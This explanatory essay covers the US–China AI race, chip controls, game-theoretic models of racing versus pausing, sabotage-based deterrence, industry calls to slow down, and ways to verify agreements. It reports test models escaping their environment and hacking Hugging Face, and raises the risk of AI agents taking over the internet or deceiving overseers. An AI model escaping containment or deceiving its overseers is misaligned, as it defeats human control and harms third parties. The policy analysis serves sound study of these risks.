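Racing can secure an advantage only if the leader stays ahead long enough to use it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in his November essay that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models or more than a few months ahead of one another.

The American lead is longer in chips than in models. In January 2026 Amodei said China was "several years behind" in making the most advanced chips in quantity, and saw "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry", SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. If both estimates are right, a lead of years in chips has produced a lead of only months in models. Leaked methods, distillation and Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres could each explain part of the difference.

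In November Amodei called for the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). An American rule that took effect on 19 November already restricts such access, but it is too new to have had much effect on Chinese models. Tighter controls might set Chinese companies further back by slowing their releases. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest one is on average three months old. If a chip shortage stretched that interval to a year, the average would be six months. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before, the company would fall about three months further behind on average, a substantial addition to a lead of six to 12 months.

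Amodei wants chip controls to lengthen the American lead so that American companies can develop their models more carefully. Advocates of racing could use the same lead to try to pull further ahead, so it is possible to support chip controls without supporting racing.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the advocates of racing two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that if both are true, a race would be self-defeating.

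If China thought American superintelligence would leave it at America's mercy, it would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win, but none of these is promising. If China did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing. Secrecy would be hard to keep because the project's use of energy and chips would probably reveal it. If China expected to win, the race would be close, and neither side would have time to spare for safety. Chinese spies could also erase the American lead by stealing the work, but stopping them would leave China with force as its only option.

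Under the same assumptions, the winner would find it harder to keep control. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's. It would also have to improve very quickly to stay ahead of every rival, which would leave engineers little time to learn how to control it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has accepted this kind of risk, arguing that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment".

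Even an AI system that obeyed its owners would give a few people enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory in the AI race could therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

Their argument works best against people who make both assumptions. Someone who wants only an ordinary technological lead over China can accept all of it, and they say such a lead does not require a race to superintelligence.

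They also give an example in which building superintelligence is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if the United States refrains, which would be just as bad for the United States. Then the United States should build. But if building also brings an independent 15 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5 per cent, and refraining is better. Even without the risk of war, refraining is better if an agreement can reduce the chance that China builds to below 10 per cent.

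Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. They assign a country a payoff of 10 if both sides refrain, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone refrains. If q is the chance that the rival refrains, the expected payoff is 10q for refraining and 1 + q for racing, so a country should refrain if q is above one ninth. The threshold is this low because they value mutual restraint much more than racing, which they think is very dangerous.

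*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead treats the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. More capability then always makes a country more secure, so each side cuts safety work to a minimum whatever the other does. But this measure leaves out the losses from a catastrophe, so it cannot show what a government that feared one would do.

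Roussel and colleagues include that fear in their model. Whether a country should race depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence, and how much harm losing control would do. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If losing control would do enough harm, both countries do best to pause. If it would do little harm, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, they may both prefer a joint pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the country behind tries to overtake it.

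A simplified example shows what could stop the trailing country from racing. Let winning be worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C. Suppose the leader has paused, and the trailing country has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it pauses too. If it races, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it avoids one, a 40 per cent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.85 × 0.4 − 0.15C, which exceeds the 0.1 value of pausing only if C is below 1.6. If chip controls cut the 40 per cent chance to 20 per cent, that threshold falls to about 0.5.

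The New Indian Express reads the model as showing that a rival stops when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. In this example, either change could stop the rival. But American officials should not assume that China fears catastrophe as much as Amodei does, and sharing evidence of dangerous incidents might do more to change China's mind than tighter chip controls would.

### Deterrence by sabotage

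The threat of sabotage might keep the peace by deterring governments from trying to dominate their rivals through AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that deliberately echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe it as a regime in which rivals respond to any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

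The proposal takes account of the danger that Katzke and Futerman identify, and it does not require governments to trust each other or sign anything. But in nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. A government relying on MAIM has to act before its rival's project succeeds, so it needs to know how close the project is. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. No comparable measurement shows that an AI system is about to become dangerous.

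A government could therefore strike too late, or attack an ordinary commercial data centre by mistake. Even a successful strike might achieve little if the developer had copies of the model elsewhere. The strategy also requires that the target not escalate, and Arbel and Tokson warn that a country that feared subjugation might strike first with nuclear weapons. Sabotage might delay a reckless project, but it is dangerous to rely on it instead of an agreement about what each side may build.

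### How developers came to back a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that automating AI research might speed up progress until no one could control the results. It said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

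The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and its signatories disagreed about whether anyone should. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

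Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he said, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, setting joint limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with China.

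WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The heads of rival companies thus said they would prefer a slower race, which fits a trust dilemma better than a Prisoner's Dilemma. But saying this is easy, and each of them might still race if the others slowed down.

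Governments were less receptive. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei had made that reaction more likely by asking China to cooperate while proposing to widen America's lead over it. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger without explaining how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

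On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block training or releases if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and planned to try a 14-day waiting period of its own.

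Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers these steps useful but much too small. The AI Futures Project, for which he writes, models how long the steps would delay the full automation of AI research. Its median estimates are about two months for the proposed waiting period and two weeks for Anthropic's shorter one, if companies kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue. These figures are very uncertain. But if Lifland is right that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slower progress, no American lead is long enough and the United States needs a deal with China.

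Other critics thought the plan would help the companies that proposed it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that big developers would write rules only they could afford to follow. That risk is real and is a good reason to let independent experts draft the rules. But the criticism does not show that the dangers are invented, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump's complaint that strong regulation would bankrupt the same companies.

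Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society slowly, because people and organisations take a long time to adapt to new technology. They want policy to focus on making society more resilient to AI's risks. If they are right, a few months' lead in models matters less than either side of the race debate assumes, because armies and companies would need much longer to make use of it. Their view is harder to apply to an AI system that could act before any organisation had adopted it.

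### Checking an agreement

Governments would need some way to catch each other cheating on an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models how much this matters. It gives keeping an agreement a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0. Suppose winning a race is worth 2, losing one is worth 0, and any race has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If inspectors detect cheating at once, the cheating government might have only an even chance of winning the race that follows, so cheating is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 2, or 0.8. If it has time to build a lead that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent, cheating is worth 1.28. With these values, keeping the agreement is worth more than cheating if detection is quick, but less if the cheating government has time to build that lead.

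Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how inspectors might detect a breach. They could visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They could then check what the chips are doing, for example by rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Another option is to limit the flow of data between groups of chips. Operators could still use each group to answer users' questions, but could not easily combine the groups to train a large model.

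Most of these methods needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Cheaters might spread a training run across many small sites, and they need fewer chips as algorithms improve. In their letter of July 2026, the employees said that the world still lacked the tools to pace development.

Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement would be particularly hard to verify from outside. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference, but China is unlikely to admit American evaluators soon. Katzke and Futerman were more hopeful in 2024 because they expected a superintelligence project to be separate from the civilian economy. The leading developers now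 sell their most capable models to ordinary businesses, so inspectors would see many commercial secrets. That puts advanced AI closer to Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone".

Governments could begin with steps that are easier than a full pause in AI development. Amodei suggests four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

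### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The gap between American and Chinese models over the next year will help show whether racing can secure a lasting lead. If Chinese models stay six to 12 months behind even as AI does more of the research and chip controls tighten, knowledge is probably leaking too fast for anyone to gain a large lead. If the gap grows to several years, a decisive advantage becomes more plausible, but the United States will also have more time to slow down safely.

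Embedded evaluators could provide evidence about whether advanced AI can be controlled. They would need to publish how often models escape their restrictions or deceive their overseers, and whether this becomes rarer as the models improve. If it doesn't become rarer, a country that wins the race may not keep control of the AI it has built. Chinese officials would have more reason to believe the results if their own experts could repeat the tests.

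The hardest thing to find out is whether China would hold back if the United States did. Chinese budgets, chip orders and any state-run superintelligence project would offer clues. Washington could also propose that each country let the other's inspectors count the chips in one large data centre. A refusal would be ambiguous, because China might suspect the United States of using the count to enforce its export controls, but acceptance would be a sign that China might hold back.

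Lifland would go further and have the United States pause AI research and development to show that it is serious, try to negotiate a slowdown, and resume only if China seems determined to race. This would test the competition argument directly, but if Chinese developers kept working and gained a month for every month of the pause, a three-month pause would erase between a quarter and a half of the American lead.
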